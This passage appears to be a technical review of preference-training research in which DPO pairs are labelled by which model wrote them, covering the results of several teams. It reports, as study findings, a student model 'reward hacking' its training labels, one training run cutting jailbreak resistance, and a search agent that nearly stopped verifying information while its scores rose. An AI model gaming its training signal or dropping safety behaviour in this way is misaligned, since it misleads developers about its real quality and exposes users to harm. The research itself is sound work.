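| SFT on answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings over two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings over three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three headings over three | 6.1 |

SFT reduced the student's headings towards three. DPO on pairs with at most three headings raised the number to 81, with nearly every word in bold. This is a far more extreme version of the overshoot in the earlier example about offers of further help. The best-fitting reward, ln(p_C/p_R), has no definite value for an answer with 81 headings because neither set of training answers contains anything like it. The student still produced such answers because it uses the same parameters for all its answers, and the change that makes three headings more likely than two apparently also makes thirty more likely than twenty.

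The reversed pairs had the opposite effect and the equal pairs had almost none, so the direction of the delta mattered. This is very strong evidence that a student can go beyond its data. It also illustrates Goodhart's law, since readers don't want such answers.

To test real differences in quality, Geng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B answer the same 50,000 prompts. They marked the 8B model's answers as chosen and trained that same model on the pairs, so by design it never saw an answer better than its own. The pairs are labelled by rank, with model size in place of a leaderboard.

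The student's average started at 63.9. SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7, while DPO raised it to 64.3. With the labels reversed, DPO lowered it to 63.2. The formula for DPO's optimum predicts these directions. When the student is itself C, π_ref equals p_C, and the optimum becomes

π*(y) ∝ p_C(y) · (p_C(y)/p_R(y))^(1/β)

so the student exaggerates whatever already sets it apart from its smaller sibling. With the labels reversed, it moves towards the sibling instead. The changes are small, though, and on one test of general reasoning the correctly labelled pairs lowered the score by 1.3 points. In the experiment's favour, Geng and colleagues chose their training settings by looking at only one of the eight benchmarks, a set of grade-school maths problems called GSM8K.

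### Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B

Geng and colleagues' main test compared their method with Tülu 3, whose preference data came from many models' answers, rated by GPT-4o. They started from the same student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which is Tülu 3 before its DPO stage, and used the same prompts, 264,806 after removing duplicates. Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model from Alibaba, wrote every chosen answer, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one. No judge rated the answers, which saved roughly $10,000 in GPT-4o ratings. Generating the answers took about 6% of the original computation.

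| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Student's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The averages now cover eleven benchmarks. The best pair's lead of 0.4 points over the Tülu 3 data means little, because it comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval 2, and the models trained on the two datasets both average 66.1 on the other ten benchmarks. Geng and colleagues also repeated their best run with five random seeds and kept the best result, as the Tülu 3 team had done. A tie is still remarkable, because GPT-4o rated the chosen answers in the Tülu 3 data at 4.44 on a five-point scale and Qwen 3B's at 3.98.

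The weak model's strength relative to the student varied by subject. Qwen 3B matched the student on average, but on MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 63.1, while the student started at 31.2 and finished at 42.6. The student may have learned from better answers on that benchmark. GSM8K is a cleaner test because Llama 3.2 3B and the student scored about the same on it, 75.7 and 76.0. Geng and colleagues report that SFT on the Llama 3B model's answers lowered the student's score to 70.3, and SFT on the 1B model's answers lowered it to 46.4. DPO that preferred the 3B model's answers to the 1B model's raised it to 81.5. The student still reached 79.8 when the chosen answers came from Qwen 1.5B, which scored only 66.2.

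Some of the pairs show differences that a model might learn from. In one, a girl brings 30 cupcakes to a class with 26 people present, two of them adults. Qwen 3B correctly answers that four are left, while Qwen 1.5B leaves out the adults and answers six. In others, the larger model gives more detail, or explains its reasoning where the smaller one gives only the answer.

The chosen answers averaged 709 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the rejected ones 777, so the data did not favor longer answers. The rejected answers were longer partly because very small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the limit. Some of the delta may therefore only reflect that the chosen model breaks down less often.

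The recipe also worked with another student, OLMo 2 7B, which rose from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 with its original preference data. The Tülu student scored 62.4 when trained with SimPO, a related method, instead of DPO. However, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, got much smaller gains from such pairs, or none, with other models.

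Geng and colleagues checked the labels by having GPT-4o judge the pairs in their best dataset. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from labelling by size alone. They attribute the difference to AlpacaEval 2, which penalises length, because the model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote longer answers.

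A size label can agree with a judge and still be wrong. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared size labels with the correct answers to GSM8K problems. In most pairs both models were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't settle the order. When only one model was right, it was the larger one about 66% of the time. Arena's voters side with the higher-rated model at a similar rate, two in three, but their votes measure preference rather than correctness.

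### What the averages left out

A ranking by general ability puts Qwen 3B above Qwen 1.5B, and the preference labels apply that order to every trait, including those on which the smaller model is better. One such trait is resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. On three jailbreak tests, Qwen 3B averaged 57.6 and Qwen 1.5B averaged 71.1. After DPO with the 3B model's answers as chosen and the 1.5B model's as rejected, the student's average on these tests fell from 90.1 to 74.7, though it refused openly harmful requests as reliably as before.

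Geng and colleagues suspect that the delta was in the wrong direction here, but that can explain only part of the drop. Llama 3.2 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 3.2 1B, yet the score of the student trained on that pair also fell, to 82.0. Training on the original Tülu 3 data lowered the student's score to 79.1. Something the datasets share, perhaps their prompts, seems to account for some of the loss, as they also suggest.

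### How large the delta has to be

Qwen 2.5 comes in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which makes 21 pairs of a larger and a smaller model. Geng and colleagues built a dataset from each pair, using 100,000 prompts, and trained the Tülu student on each dataset. To measure the deltas, they had GPT-4o rate 10,000 answers from each model on a scale from one to five.

The student's average rose with the delta up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve, even though its makers had built it quite differently. That data and the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B both lie past the point where the curve flattens, which would explain why they gave the student similar averages.

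Two of the 21 datasets made the student worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the strongest model, the 72B, and the rejected answers came from the 32B or the 14B. During training the probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fell, which the DPO loss permits. Geng and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that this does more harm when both answers are far better than the student's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely. If they're right, pairing adjacent models at the top of a leaderboard, whose order is already close to random, would be an especially poor way to train a small student.

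The quality of the chosen answers also mattered, up to a point. Geng and colleagues looked at the most successful pairing for each chosen model. Qwen 1.5B, which was much weaker than the student, gave a smaller gain than expected from its delta. From the 3B model upwards, though, better chosen answers added little. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the student, and it helped more the stronger that model was. Even so, DPO with the 3B model's answers as chosen beat SFT on the 72B model's answers. SFT was at a disadvantage because the student had already learned from GPT-4o's answers in its own SFT stage.

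### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

Geng and colleagues also proved a theorem about a much simpler kind of model. It uses a linear classifier, which sorts inputs into two classes. Each input x is a list of d numbers drawn from a bell curve, and its true label is 1 if its dot product with a fixed arrow θ* is positive or zero, and 0 otherwise. The student and its two teachers are also arrows, each sorting inputs by the same rule. How often one of them is right depends only on the angle between its arrow and θ*:

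accuracy = 1 − angle/180°

An angle of 36° gives an accuracy of 80%, 54° gives 70% and 72° gives 60%. The theorem uses the cosines of these angles, which are about 0.81 for the student (α_0), 0.59 for the stronger teacher (α_c) and 0.31 for the weaker teacher (α_r).

For each input, the stronger teacher's label y_c counts as chosen and the weaker teacher's label y_r as rejected. The loss is a stripped-down relative of DPO's:

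L = −[ ln p(y_c | x) − ln p(y_r | x) ]

Each training step then moves the student in the direction (y_c − y_r)·x. This is zero when the teachers agree, so the student learns only from inputs on which they disagree. One teacher must be right on each of those inputs, and it is more often the stronger one. Two otherwise unrelated teachers with accuracies of 70% and 60% disagree on about 44% of inputs, and the stronger is right in about 61% of those cases.

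Averaged over many inputs, the student moves along the arrow

v = θ_c − θ_r

where θ_c and θ_r are the teachers' arrows, scaled to length one. Part of v points along θ*, and the length of that part is α_c − α_r. It is positive whenever the stronger teacher really is stronger, even if both are poor. The rest of v is at right angles to θ* and reflects the teachers' particular mistakes. Moving along v helps the student if

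κ = (α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) − α_0 · ⟨e_0, e_v⟩ > 0

Here e_0 and e_v are the parts of the student's arrow and of v perpendicular to θ*, and ⟨e_0, e_v⟩ is their dot product. The first term is the useful signal. It grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets closer to perfect. The second term does harm when the difference between the teachers points the same way as the student's mistakes. In a space with many dimensions, two random arrows are nearly always close to perpendicular, so this term is usually close to zero.

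According to the theorem, training makes the student more accurate with high probability if κ is positive, d is large enough, each step is small and uses fresh inputs, and training stops at the right time. In Geng and colleagues' example, the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs with these accuracies improve the student.

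The guarantee covers the direction of the change but not its size, which can be tiny. If all the mistakes in the example are perpendicular to one another, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. Further training then turns the student towards v, which is only 57% accurate, worse than either teacher.

The student can reach a much higher accuracy if the two teachers make the same kind of mistakes, because what they share largely cancels in θ_c − θ_r. If their mistakes point in exactly the same direction and are unrelated to the student's, the best reachable accuracy is about 87%. This cancellation may be one reason to take both models from the same family, and it resembles the reasoning behind RLCD, where a single model wrote both answers. But training worsens a mistake that the student shares with the stronger teacher and not with the weaker one.

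The theorem's setting is far simpler than that of real language models. It assumes randomly drawn teachers, whereas real models learn from largely the same internet data. Its loss also lacks the part of DPO that gives less weight to pairs the student already ranks correctly. And it predicts that gains keep growing with the gap between the teachers, while the 21 Qwen datasets show a plateau. The theorem does show that a student can, in principle, learn from two teachers that are both worse than itself.

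### Deltas in reasoning

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tried the idea on NVIDIA's Nemotron 8B, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. The training prompts were 16,500 maths problems. In one dataset, the chosen answers came from s1 7B and the rejected ones from s1 3B, two small open reasoning models. In the other, the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the answers, and a checker marked the correct ones as chosen and the incorrect ones as rejected.

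DPO on either dataset improved the student's maths by a similar amount, while SFT on s1 7B's answers made it worse. These teachers were much weaker than the student. On AIME 2024, a difficult American maths competition, the student scored 61.0% before training, while s1 7B scored 18.5% and s1 3B scored 4.8%.

Lee and colleagues then kept s1 3B as the rejected model and took the chosen answers from increasingly strong models, up to Nemotron 49B. The student's maths scores barely changed, but its science and programming scores rose steadily. The researchers attribute the rise to the widening gap between the chosen and rejected models. But because the rejected model was fixed, a wider gap always came with better chosen answers, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

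Lee and colleagues also asked whether the delta was simply a matter of right and wrong answers. They had Nemotron 4B write several solutions to each of 3,500 problems, then paired the solutions in all four combinations of correct and incorrect. The student started at 71.1% on maths. Training it to prefer correct solutions over incorrect ones gave the best result, 73.0%, and training it to prefer one incorrect solution over another gave the worst, 71.9%. All four pairings raised the score, even the one that preferred incorrect solutions over correct ones.

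This is hard to reconcile with delta learning, because reversing the labels did harm in both of Geng and colleagues' controlled experiments. Lee and colleagues conclude that the student learns more from the quality of the reasoning than from the final answer. That would fit the hypothesis if the incorrect solutions in the reversed pairs were better reasoned, but there's no obvious reason to expect that. The effects may also be too small to interpret. The four results lie within 1.1 points of one another, and Lee and colleagues kept the best-performing checkpoint from each run, which can produce a small gain by itself.

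Their results on selecting data are more useful. An AI judge rated every solution from s1 32B and s1 3B on five aspects of reasoning, and they kept the pairs whose ratings differed most. Training on 5,000 of these pairs did about as well as training on all 16,500. The most reliable aspect for choosing pairs was whether each step followed from the one before. The labels still came from the models' order, but a judge had to read the text to select the pairs, much like the filters that made Kim and colleagues' size ranking usable.

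Sun and colleagues found further support by training Qwen3 8B on three sets of answers to GSM8K problems, each from a pair of models weaker than the student. Training on one set at a time raised the student's average on four reasoning benchmarks from 72.5 to between 73.3 and 77.2. Mixing all three sets gave 74.9, less than the best set alone. Training separately on each set and then merging the changes to the student's parameters gave 79.3. However, a pair from a family of search models made the student worse. By then a released model had already used the idea, in a preference stage described in *Olmo 3* (2025).

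### Whether the chosen answers have to be good

Geng and colleagues found that improving the chosen answers stops helping much once they reach the student's level. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with the same student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They used judged pairs, collecting five answers to each prompt and having a reward model sort them into best, high, medium, low and worst. They then varied the chosen and rejected answers separately. The results below are for about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts.

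| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | None | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 |

Improving the chosen answer from low to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. Improving the rejected answer from worst to high, which narrows the quality gap between the two, lowered the score by only 2.9 points. Pan and colleagues also built datasets with a roughly constant gap, where improving the chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points. With identical chosen answers, a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

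Their theoretical argument starts from the same optimum as before, π_ref · (p_C/p_R)^(1/β). They point out that the ratio stays small for answers C rarely writes, whatever R does there, so two quite different rejected models can lead to much the same student. This is true, but it assumes that the rejected models differ mainly on those answers. Qwen 3B and Qwen 1.5B belong to the same family and write similar answers, so the choice of R can change the ratio on the answers C does write.

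They also prove that when the rejected answers always come from the current student, DPO with a small β works almost like SFT on the chosen answers. In their test, SFT scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and this form of DPO scored 37.6. The quality of the chosen answers does limit the student in this setup, because training keeps comparing them with the student's own latest answers. In delta learning, the rejected answers come from a fixed, weaker model, and the student can keep moving away from that model even after it surpasses the one that wrote the chosen answers.

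Much of the disagreement comes from these differences in setting. Pan and colleagues also had some success with weak pairs. Training the student to prefer low-quality answers over the worst ones doubled its score on AlpacaEval 2. Their wider gaps may have had little effect because all their gaps were already past Geng and colleagues' plateau. We can't check this directly, because one team measured quality with a reward model's scores and the other with GPT-4o's ratings.

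The choice of benchmark matters too. Pan and colleagues' largest effects are on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers, while Geng and colleagues average it with ten other tests. On GSM8K, improving the chosen answers from low to best added only 1.1 points. But in their constant-gap datasets, better chosen answers also raised scores on other benchmarks by 0.7 to 3.1 points, so the benefit isn't limited to tests scored by an AI judge.

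Researchers disagree about whether a student can become much better than its chosen answers, and Geng and colleagues, who argue that it can, have the better evidence. Pan and colleagues consider this unreasonable to expect, and they prove that DPO can't change the probability of a good answer that is missing from the data. But that result can hold only for a student that adjusts each answer's probability separately, which the model that went from three headings to 81 didn't do. The Tülu student also scored 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 17.8 for Qwen 3B.

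Pan and colleagues have the better evidence on whether improving the chosen answers is worth the effort, because they varied quality while holding the gap between chosen and rejected answers nearly fixed, and averaged three runs for each result. Developers should probably use better chosen answers if they can get them. Otherwise, they should take the chosen answers from a model at about the student's level and the rejected answers from a clearly weaker model in the same family, then test the trained student for traits on which the weaker model was better.

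## Experiments in which ranking models was not enough

Geng and colleagues labeled preference pairs by which model wrote each answer, without judging the answers themselves. Their best dataset worked as well as pairs labeled by judging the answers. When other researchers labeled pairs by model, the models they trained improved less than with judged pairs, and some performed worse than before training.

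### The same answers with different labels

Huang and Goyal ran the best-controlled comparison, because they changed only the labels. Their two datasets contained the same answers from Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. In one, a reward model picked the better answer, while the other always labelled Gemma's answer as chosen. They trained models on each dataset with DPO, and an AI judge then scored those models on AlpacaEval, MT-Bench (conversations marked out of ten) and Arena-Hard (difficult prompts from Arena).

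| Student | Labels | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Before training | 14.15 | 15.34 | 4.66 | 10.88 |
| | Reward model | 20.01 | 21.61 | 5.01 | 13.61 |
| | Gemma always chosen | 10.31 | 8.20 | 4.54 | 14.94 |
| Llama 2 7B | Before training | 12.57 | 10.43 | 5.41 | 8.90 |
| | Reward model | 14.13 | 11.51 | 5.52 | 10.55 |
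| | Gemma always chosen | 13.26 | 8.99 | 5.24 | 6.68 |

Huang and Goyal report conflicting figures for the most dramatic result. For Gemma over Mistral, their main table gives the 1B student a length-controlled AlpacaEval score of 10.31 and a raw win rate of 8.20. An appendix gives 17.79 and 13.79 for that pairing and lists the main table's figures under Gemma over Llama 3 8B. If the appendix is right, the fixed order raised the length-controlled score by 3.6 points instead of lowering it by 3.8. Either way, the raw win rate fell, and both scores were lower than with the reward model's labels.

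On Arena-Hard, the 1B student got its best result with the fixed order. The fixed order also did better on one score for a third student, Gemma 2B, for which it ranked Llama 3 8B over Mistral. Gemma's raw AlpacaEval score rose from 10.3 to 16.2 with the fixed order and to 15.0 with the reward model's labels. Across three students with four scores each, the fixed order gave a lower score than the reward model's labels in ten of twelve cases, but it left the student worse than before training in only about half of them.

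A reward model and an AI judge may score the same kinds of answers highly, which would favour the pairs labelled by the reward model on these tests. But the gap also appears on questions with known answers. Llama 2's score on GSM8K fell from 23.3 to 22.2 with the reward model's labels and to 18.6 with the fixed order. On MixEval-Hard, a mix of hard questions from many benchmarks, its score rose from 24.6 to 25.7 with the reward model's labels and fell to 20.6 with the fixed order.

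Huang and Goyal looked for the ten tokens whose frequency rose most, to see what Llama 2 had picked up from the fixed order. They counted five as emojis, and most of the others were asterisks for bold text and bullet points. The same marks were much more common in Gemma's answers than in Mistral's. One of the supposed emojis is the code for a line break, so part of the change was in layout. The student's answers shrank from 1,502 to 1,166 characters on average, which probably explains why its length-controlled score rose while its raw score fell.

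GPT-4o mini then named the three most noticeable differences between the two answers in each of 200 pairs. In the training data, 39.9% of these differences were real improvements, such as better facts, when the reward model set the labels, and 36.3% were when Gemma always won. When Huang and Goyal compared Llama 2's answers from before and after training in the same way, the shares were 28.7% and 18.8%. The gap between the two labeling methods thus grew from 3.6 percentage points in the training data to 9.9 in Llama 2's answers, as one would expect if a habit that consistently marks the preferred answer is easier to learn than quality.

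Preferring human-written answers caused the same problem. Huang and Goyal used people's solutions to GSM8K problems as the chosen answers and Llama 2's own as the rejected ones, and the student's accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%. The human solutions contained more digits, and the student learned to pad its answers with repetitive, meaningless calculations.

Huang and Goyal propose a measure of how much of the difference within a pair is useful, which they call the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM):

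DCRM = (σ(r_Δ) − 0.5) / (e_Δ + p_Δ + 1)

Here r_Δ is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected one's, and e_Δ is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one answer into the other. p_Δ is the gap between the log-probabilities that the untrained student assigns to the two answers. When r_Δ is 0.04, the numerator is about 0.01. The DCRM is then 0.00002 if e_Δ and p_Δ add up to 499, and five times as high if they add up to 99. It is negative when the reward model scores the rejected answer above the chosen one.

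Datasets with a higher average DCRM tended to produce better students. Average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the gain in length-controlled AlpacaEval score, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone, but its correlation with MT-Bench was only 0.20. DCRM is little help in judging the fixed order, because both two-model datasets contain the same answers at the same distances. The fixed order has a lower DCRM only because it contradicts the reward model more often.

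### GPT-4 Turbo over the student's own answers

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports a failure in a case where there was little doubt which model was better. The student, Llama 3 8B, wrote the rejected answers to 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 17 points higher on MixEval-Hard, wrote the chosen ones. Training the student on these pairs with DPO lowered its MixEval-Hard score by 5.0 points, even at the best of 18 checkpoints. SFT on GPT-4 Turbo's answers alone raised it by 2.5 points. On a later version of the test, DPO lowered the score by 3.1 points and SFT raised it by 5.1.

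This is the reverse of delta learning, where SFT hurt and DPO helped. The choice of β may explain the difference. According to the formula for DPO's optimum, when the student is itself the rejected model, DPO amounts to imitating the chosen model if β is 1, but D'Oosterlinck and colleagues set it to 0.1.

Suppose GPT-4 Turbo ends 60% of its answers with an offer of further help and the student ends 40% that way. SFT would move the student towards 60%. GPT-4 Turbo's odds of ending this way are 2.25 times the student's, and DPO multiplies the student's odds by 2.25 to the tenth power, or about 3,300, so at DPO's optimum the student would end more than 99.9% of its answers with the offer. SFT on a much better model's answers copies that model's habits at their normal strength, along with its skill, whereas DPO can exaggerate all of those habits.

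### How well a habit predicts the label

Curci and colleagues worked out how much a habit gives away about the label. Take any property that an answer either has or lacks, such as bullet points, and imagine a guesser that can see nothing else. If only one answer in a pair has the property, the guesser names that one as chosen (or always the other one, if that works better). If both have it or neither does, the guesser tosses a coin. With p_c and p_r as the shares of the chosen and rejected models' answers that have property f, the guesser's accuracy is

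Acc_f = 1/2 + |p_c − p_r|/2

Suppose the chosen model offers further help in 60% of its answers and the rejected model in 20%. The guess is right in the 48% of pairs (0.60 × 0.80) where only the chosen answer contains the offer, and wrong in the 8% (0.40 × 0.20) where only the rejected answer does. In the remaining 44%, both answers or neither contain it, so the guess is a coin flip and is right half the time. Overall, the guess is right in 48% + 22% = 70% of pairs, which matches the formula. A larger dataset doesn't help, because the new pairs have the same bias.

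Labels based on model rank can also track correctness only weakly. In Sun and colleagues' GSM8K pairs, the larger model was right 6.3 to 7.7 percentage points more often than the smaller one, so correctness alone would predict only 53% or 54% of the labels. In Curci and colleagues' pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, the chosen answer was the longer one 82% of the time. The two datasets used different prompts, but labels that track length this much better than correctness are a poor way to teach maths.

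The formula alone doesn't predict failure. Sun and colleagues' GSM8K pairs still improved their student, and the formula also applies to Geng and colleagues' successful pairs. Pairs can also differ usefully in more than the final answer, since Lee and colleagues got gains from pairs in which both answers were wrong.

An overall average can hide the problem. Suppose the chosen model uses headings in 80% of its maths answers and 20% of its programming answers, and the rejected model does the opposite. If there are as many maths prompts as programming prompts, each model uses headings half the time and the formula gives 50%, no better than chance. But the accuracy within each subject is 80%, and a student can infer the subject from the prompt.

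Drawing each pair from a larger pool of models should weaken the link between a model's stylistic habit and the preference label. A model that often uses bullet points then writes the chosen answer in some pairs and the rejected answer in others, so its influence partly cancels out. Curci and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cancel out if stronger models generally use more bullet points.

### Same-family pairs that failed

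To test their theory, Curci and colleagues took the preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, and kept its prompts but replaced the answers. In the original, several models had written the answers and an AI judge had ranked them. In five replacement datasets, a larger model wrote every chosen answer and a smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected one. The pairs were Qwen3 4B over 0.6B, Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, OLMo 2 7B over 1B, OLMo 2 32B over 1B, and Gemma 2 27B over 9B. Two further datasets mixed answers from more models, also without a judge. The table gives the change in each student's average benchmark score.

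| Student | Score before | Judged, many models | Single pairs, average of five | Seven models mixed | Nine models, ranked by benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, after SFT | 38.75 | +4.80 | −0.14 | – | – |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 40.19 | +3.18 | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.42 | +3.83 | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 35.98 | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.93 | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 |

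For OLMo 2 1B, results from single pairs ranged from −0.88 to +0.67, so they mostly failed to help but did no serious damage. Like OLMo, the other students gained far more from the judged data, except for Mistral, which gained little from any of the data. One pair, Gemma 2 27B over 9B, gave Mistral slightly more than the judged data did (+0.80).

During training, Curci and colleagues tracked how often the student had come to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one, compared with its starting point. This accuracy was about 27% higher with single pairs than with judged data, though the benchmark scores barely moved. They call this reward hacking, because the student gets better at telling the answers apart without getting better at the tasks. The higher accuracy is good evidence that the single-pair labels were easier to predict, but weaker evidence of why the student failed to improve,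 because a judge's inconsistent labels would lower the accuracy on judged data even without reward hacking.

Curci and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to separate chosen from rejected GSM8K answers using eleven formatting features, such as bold text, numbered lists and the markers around a final answer, but not length. Given a random chosen answer and a random rejected one, the classifier would rate the chosen one higher 83% of the time for one OLMo 2 pair, and 100% of the time for another pair that they picked as an extreme case. So the student could have learned formatting as a shortcut even without a difference in length. It is less certain that it did, since they couldn't remove these features from a large, varied dataset and train again.

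For the last column of the table, they used nine models from different families instead of single pairs. They sorted the models into three tiers by their scores on tests of instruction following, maths and programming, and always labelled a higher-tier model's response as better than a lower-tier model's. This is very close to training on a leaderboard, because every label came from benchmark scores. The four students gained 1.0 points on average, compared with 0.4 with single pairs and 2.5 with the judged data. Most of the improvement was on IFEval, the instruction-following test, where three of the students gained between 6 and 9 points.

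The nine-model dataset changed which models wrote the responses as well as how many there were. The seven-model dataset used models from the earlier pairs, so it comes closer to testing diversity alone, and its average gain was only 0.65. Both mixes were less diverse than they sound. In the nine-model dataset, responses from the top three models were always chosen and those from the bottom three always rejected, so only the middle three models appeared on both sides. No model appeared on both sides in the seven-model dataset, so in both cases much of the link between which model wrote a response and how it was labeled must have remained.

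Pairing models from the same family also failed when Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to answer questions with a search tool. Training it to prefer the answers of the 7B ZeroSearch model to those of the 3B version lowered its score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several searches to answer. ZeroSearch models are trained with a language model that imitates a search engine. Sun and colleagues suspect that different imitators presented different levels of difficulty, so the two ZeroSearch models differed in more than skill. They haven't tested this, but pairs from SSRL, another method in which models teach themselves to search, failed in a similar way.

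Four other families did help, raising the student's average over seven search benchmarks by 0.2 to 3.0 points. But the best of these pairs (Search-R1 7B over 3B) also greatly changed the student's behavior. On MuSiQue questions, the student adapted its searches to what it had found 89% of the time, up from 24%, but verified information only 5% of the time, down from 57%. Most users would want the student to keep verifying information, and the higher benchmark average did not show that it had nearly stopped.

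### Why similar pairs worked elsewhere

Geng and colleagues gained 6.2 points from a single pair of models, while Curci and colleagues gained almost nothing. Mixing model families can't explain the difference, because all five of Curci and colleagues' pairs stayed within a family, as did ZeroSearch, though mixing may have hurt the student models of Huang and Goyal and of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues. A diverse pool of models to write the responses can't be essential either, since Geng and colleagues used only two.

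Every dataset in Curci and colleagues' experiments had the same prompts, so the prompts don't explain why judged data did better there. Different prompts could still explain part of the difference between studies. But Sun and colleagues succeeded with fewer than 7,500 grade-school maths problems, so the method doesn't seem to need a special mixture of prompts.

The student's strength relative to the chosen model seems to matter more. Huang and Goyal, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, and Curci and colleagues in training OLMo 2 1B all took their chosen answers from models clearly stronger than the student. Geng and colleagues' best pair had a chosen model at the student's level, and Sun and colleagues used chosen models weaker than the student. A much stronger model differs from the student in many ways at once, and DPO can exaggerate any of them. Pan and colleagues did find that better chosen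 answers help, but their labels came from a reward model that had scored the answers. But Xu and colleagues' LLaMA 7B learned from GPT-4's answers, and most of Geng and colleagues' pairs with large chosen models worked too.

Some of the disagreement comes from how the teams measured success and prepared the answers. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for roughly a third of Geng and colleagues' gain, going by Pan and colleagues' starting score for the same student. Curci and colleagues used no test of that kind. They also discarded answers that hit the length limit, whereas Geng and colleagues' student may have gained partly from learning to avoid such answers.

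The loss function also differed. Huang and Goyal used ordinary DPO with β at 0.1. Curci and colleagues set β to 5 or 10 but divided each answer's term by the answer's length, so the effective value for a 500-token answer was only 0.01 or 0.02. Their students were also sensitive to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At 10⁻⁶, the highest rate they tried, single pairs often made the student much worse, and the best results often came at 10⁻⁷. If a developer reuses settings from judged data, a dataset that would otherwise just fail to help could make the student worse.

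None of these teams varied all the factors one at a time, so any explanation is partly a guess. The most likely one is that a pair works when the two models differ more in quality than in everything else. Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, Geng and colleagues' best pair, wrote answers of similar length, whereas Qwen3 4B usually wrote more than Qwen3 0.6B. OLMo 2 32B and 1B, whose answers were almost the same length, were also the best single pair for the last four students in the table, with an average gain of 0.95 points. But that pair didn't help OLMo 2 1B, so similar length doesn't guarantee that a pair will work.

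### Remedies

Huang and Goyal's remedy is to choose better pairs. Gemma and Mistral each write five answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the cross-model pair with the highest DCRM, whichever model wrote the better answer. This raised Llama 3.2 1B's length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 20.0 to 24.5, while choosing the pair with the largest reward gap, without considering distance, raised it to 21.7. Llama 2's score rose from 14.1 to 16.8 with DCRM and to 16.2 with the reward gap, so most of its gain came from having more answers to choose from. When Huang and Goyal paired Llama 2's own answers by similarity alone, the student scored 14.8, compared with 22.4 for the full measure. The method works, but it requires a reward model to score every answer, so the developer no longer uses the ranking to decide which answer is better.

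D'Oosterlinck and colleagues kept the stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, but had it revise each of the student's answers as lightly as possible, and used the revision as the chosen answer. The two answers then shared 43% of their distinct tokens on average, up from 24% when GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch. At the best checkpoint, DPO on these pairs raised the student's MixEval-Hard score by 0.6 points, whereas the original pairs had lowered it by 5.0. This method still needs no judge, only a model good enough to improve the student's work. As in RLCD, most habits appear in both the chosen and rejected answers, so they cancel out in the comparison.

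They got much more out of the revisions with a different loss. DPO cares only about the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, while their anchored preference optimization (APO) also fixes which way each probability should move. Write r_w and r_l for β times the logarithm of π_θ/π_ref for the chosen and rejected answers. One version, for chosen answers better than the student's own, has the loss

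L_zero = −σ(r_w) + σ(r_l)

which raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's. Another, for chosen answers worse than the student's own, is

L_down = σ(r_w) − σ(r_w − r_l)

which lowers both, the rejected one more. With L_zero, the revised answers raised the student's score by 7.7 points at the best checkpoint and by 2.9 on average over all 18. On the answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch, the same loss still lowered the score by 1.7 points at best. A better loss gets more out of good pairs but doesn't rescue bad ones.

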